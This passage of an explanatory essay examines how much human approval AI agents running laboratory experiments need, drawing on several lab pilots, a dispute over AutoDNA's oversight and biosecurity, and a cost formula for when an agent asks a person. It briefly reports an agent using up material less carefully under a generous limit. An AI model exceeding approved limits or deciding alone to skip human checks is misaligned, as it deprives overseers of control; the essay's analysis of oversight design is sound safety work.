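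People had also done all the irreversible chemistry by hand before the agent began. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent can make measurements within approved limits, but weak evidence about letting one mix reagents. The checks don't assess chemical hazards, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate hazard assessment before a person approves the limits.

The size of a limit can also change how an agent works. The researchers replayed the recorded measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different limits. The agent found the best well in every campaign that allowed eight or more injections, typically on about the seventh. In the one campaign that allowed 28, enough for every well, it went through the plate in order and reached the best well only on the 21st. This could be chance, since there was only one such run, but it suggests that an agent may use material less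 carefully when a person approves a generous limit.

### Alerts at night and questions during a run

At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots mix powders and bake them in furnaces, and people help mainly when something goes wrong. The robots can't always reset themselves, so a graduate student tries to fix problems such as jams and spills remotely at night. Work also stops when a starting material runs out, and the system sends alerts by email and Slack (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

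Halting first gives the student time to think, and a powder in a closed container will often keep until morning. A sample in a hot furnace is different, because it continues to bake unless the furnace also has instructions for a halt. Remote help has a physical limit as well. A student can restart a program from bed but can't wipe up a spill without a suitable robot. Similarly, when bubbles formed in a reagent at Tetsuwan Scientific, the system's proposed recovery depended on a person, who carried the plate to a centrifuge and back, according to the essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*

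A-Lab's researchers also set the direction of the work and decide what to test next. People are still needed to judge the results, too. In 2023 the laboratory reported making dozens of new materials, but it later had to correct the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. No alert would have caught that problem, because the robots had not malfunctioned.

*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes a pilot at the University of Washington in which a researcher decides whether to stop an experiment while it is running. The experiment is a qPCR, which copies a chosen piece of DNA through repeated heating and cooling and measures the amount after each cycle. The agent monitors the curve of these measurements, then asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the system halts the copying and holds the sample at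 4 °C.

Anthropic's summary of the same pilot instead says that the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, and doesn't mention a person's decision. The summary may have left out that step. The difference is important for a laboratory that wants to copy the system, because under the first description a run could continue too long if nobody answers.

### The dispute over AutoDNA

AutoDNA, an autonomous laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, carries out a much longer chain of work. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, reports that *Nature* published the research on 4 November 2026. Its AI agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the experiment, write the code, run the instruments and use the results to revise the design. In one demonstration, AutoDNA used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and recover it accurately.

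Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents and restocked supplies. They also helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks nevertheless doubts that the system has enough human oversight. Turner quotes his objection from Nature's news coverage: "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop." Haibo Chen, a co-author of the research, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including steps that a person must explicitly authorise and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

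Chen accepts much of the objection in reply. The remaining disagreement is about how closely people need to follow the work. One scientist quoted by GEN, a biotechnology magazine, would have people set the goals without always directing the steps toward them. Some delegation is unavoidable in AutoDNA's long run, because a person who spent ten seconds approving each of the 11,382 operations would need almost 32 hours for the approvals alone.

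James Zou's commentary, also in Nature and quoted by Turner, separates operational safety (whether the equipment carries out an experiment without accidents) from biosecurity (whether someone could use the laboratory to make something dangerous). AutoDNA first runs its code in a simulation, which might catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. But a program that makes a dangerous DNA sequence could pass the same simulation if its movements are all correct.

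Zou therefore wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before they begin. A pause button helps only if someone already knows that the experiment is dangerous. Turner adds that laboratories should control access and record who authorised each experiment. He also wants whole systems tested to check that the screening identifies prohibited work.

The risk so far concerns future systems. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals, and the research doesn't show that a novice could use it for dangerous work. But Zou's distinction also applies to the Toronto study, whose checks concern operations. Someone has to approve the purpose of an experiment separately from the use of the equipment, and the technician who knows the robot best may not be qualified to judge the biology.

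### The price of asking

An agent that asks too often wastes time, as QuEra found when experiments stayed paused overnight. Suppose a laboratory is scheduled to run for ten hours overnight, and at the start of each hour the agent has a 10% chance of having a question and stopping until morning. The laboratory would run for an average of 5.9 hours.

Whether the pauses are worthwhile depends on the losses they prevent. If a ruined sample takes a week of machine time (168 hours) to replace, pausing for questions saves time overall only if it prevents such a loss on more than about one night in 41. The laboratory can reduce the time lost by letting a question block only the sample it concerns. The agent can put that sample somewhere safe and continue with the others.

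Asking a person for approval too often may also make their decisions worse. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* warns that a person who has to approve every routine step may begin to approve by reflex. The essay offers no measurements of this, but a simple calculation makes it plausible. If one in 1,000 of AutoDNA's operations were wrong, the reviewer would have to find about 11 bad commands among more than 11,000 good ones. *Safe-SDL* similarly says that operators who receive too much data become less attentive, so the display should highlight anomalies and decisions and leave out routine information.

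A person may also answer too late, when the bench has changed or a reaction has already overheated.

An agent that asks for approval too rarely can ruin a sample, damage an instrument or hurt someone. It can also spoil an experiment without damaging anything, for example by changing the conditions halfway through so that the results can't be compared. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* therefore separates three permissions that Carnegie Mellon's agent used when it reran its experiment: to judge whether a measurement is good enough, to use up another plate, and to change the concentration. A laboratory could grant the agent the first two and leave the third to a person. The essay recommends that a person approve a procedure and a budget in advance, and that the agent ask about any significant departure from them.

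### A rule for when to ask

What counts as a significant departure depends on whether the laboratory can undo the action, how much harm it could do, how familiar it is and how much time there is. The first three can go into one comparison. Let $p$ be the chance that the action goes wrong, $L$ the loss if it does, and $r$ the share of that loss the laboratory can make good. Let $q$ be the chance that a person would catch the mistake, and $C$ the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking is worthwhile if

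$$q\,p\,(1-r)\,L > C$$

For a fully reversible action, $r$ is 1 and there is no reason to ask a person to approve it. If people approve requests by reflex, $q$ is close to zero and asking achieves little, no matter how dangerous the action is.

Novelty affects $p$. The $3/n$ limit used earlier for accident rates also applies to $p$ after $n$ similar actions without a failure. For a completely new action there is no such evidence, so a cautious laboratory would set $p$ to 1. Suppose a person catches 80% of mistakes, asking costs €5, and the laboratory can't recover any of the loss. The agent should then ask every time until it has built up this record:

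| Loss if the action goes wrong | Successes before the agent can stop asking |
|---|---|
| €20 | About 10 |
| €200 | About 96 |
| €20,000 | About 9,600 |

In practice, the last row means that a person should always decide. The same applies to harm that nobody should trade against a delay, such as an injury. Time has to come first, because a question is useless if the harm happens before the answer. This gives an order for the decisions:

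1. If harm could occur before a person can answer, the control system takes a protective step that people approved beforehand, and then alerts someone.
2. If the action could injure someone, create dangerous material, use up something irreplaceable or exceed an approved limit, the agent leaves everything in a safe state and waits for a person.
3. For all other actions, the comparison above determines whether the agent asks.

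People have to enter the losses and list the irreplaceable materials, and software outside the agent has to apply the rule. Otherwise an agent that underestimates a danger would also conclude that it needn't ask a person. The agent may ask more often than the rule requires, but not less often. The rule also has to count the total losses over a campaign. Losing one spare plate may matter little, but an agent that discards ten in a row should have to explain why.

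As a first test, suppose the Toronto agent gets a poor measurement at two in the morning and wants to repeat it. The repeat would use a tiny part of the sample and, if a run takes 15 minutes, that much instrument time. Waiting until eight o'clock for a person's approval could leave the instrument idle for six hours, long enough for 24 measurements. Even a repeat that was certain to fail would waste less than the wait, so the agent should go ahead as long as the repeat is within the approved number of injections.

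The DNA-copying run is harder if the DNA comes from a patient's only tissue sample and the laboratory needs the copies for further work. Too many cycles can add by-products and copying errors that nobody can fully remove. If a cycle takes two minutes and the researcher answers after ten, the machine will have completed five more cycles, enough to multiply the DNA by up to 32. Continuing while waiting is therefore riskier than pausing, since a cooled sample can usually go through more cycles later. Under the first step of the rule, the machine should go to its 4 °C hold before anyone answers, and the researcher then decides whether to resume. If the laboratory needed only the measured curve and had plenty of DNA, extra cycles would waste little more than time, and the agent could decide alone.

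The third case is the heated vessel described earlier, where the reaction keeps accelerating and passes its limit 17 seconds after the heater shuts off. Nobody can read a message, understand the problem and reply in that time, so the controller has to start the cooling, and if necessary the quench, without human approval. A chemist can still choose the temperature at which the controller sacrifices the batch, but has to set it before the reaction starts.
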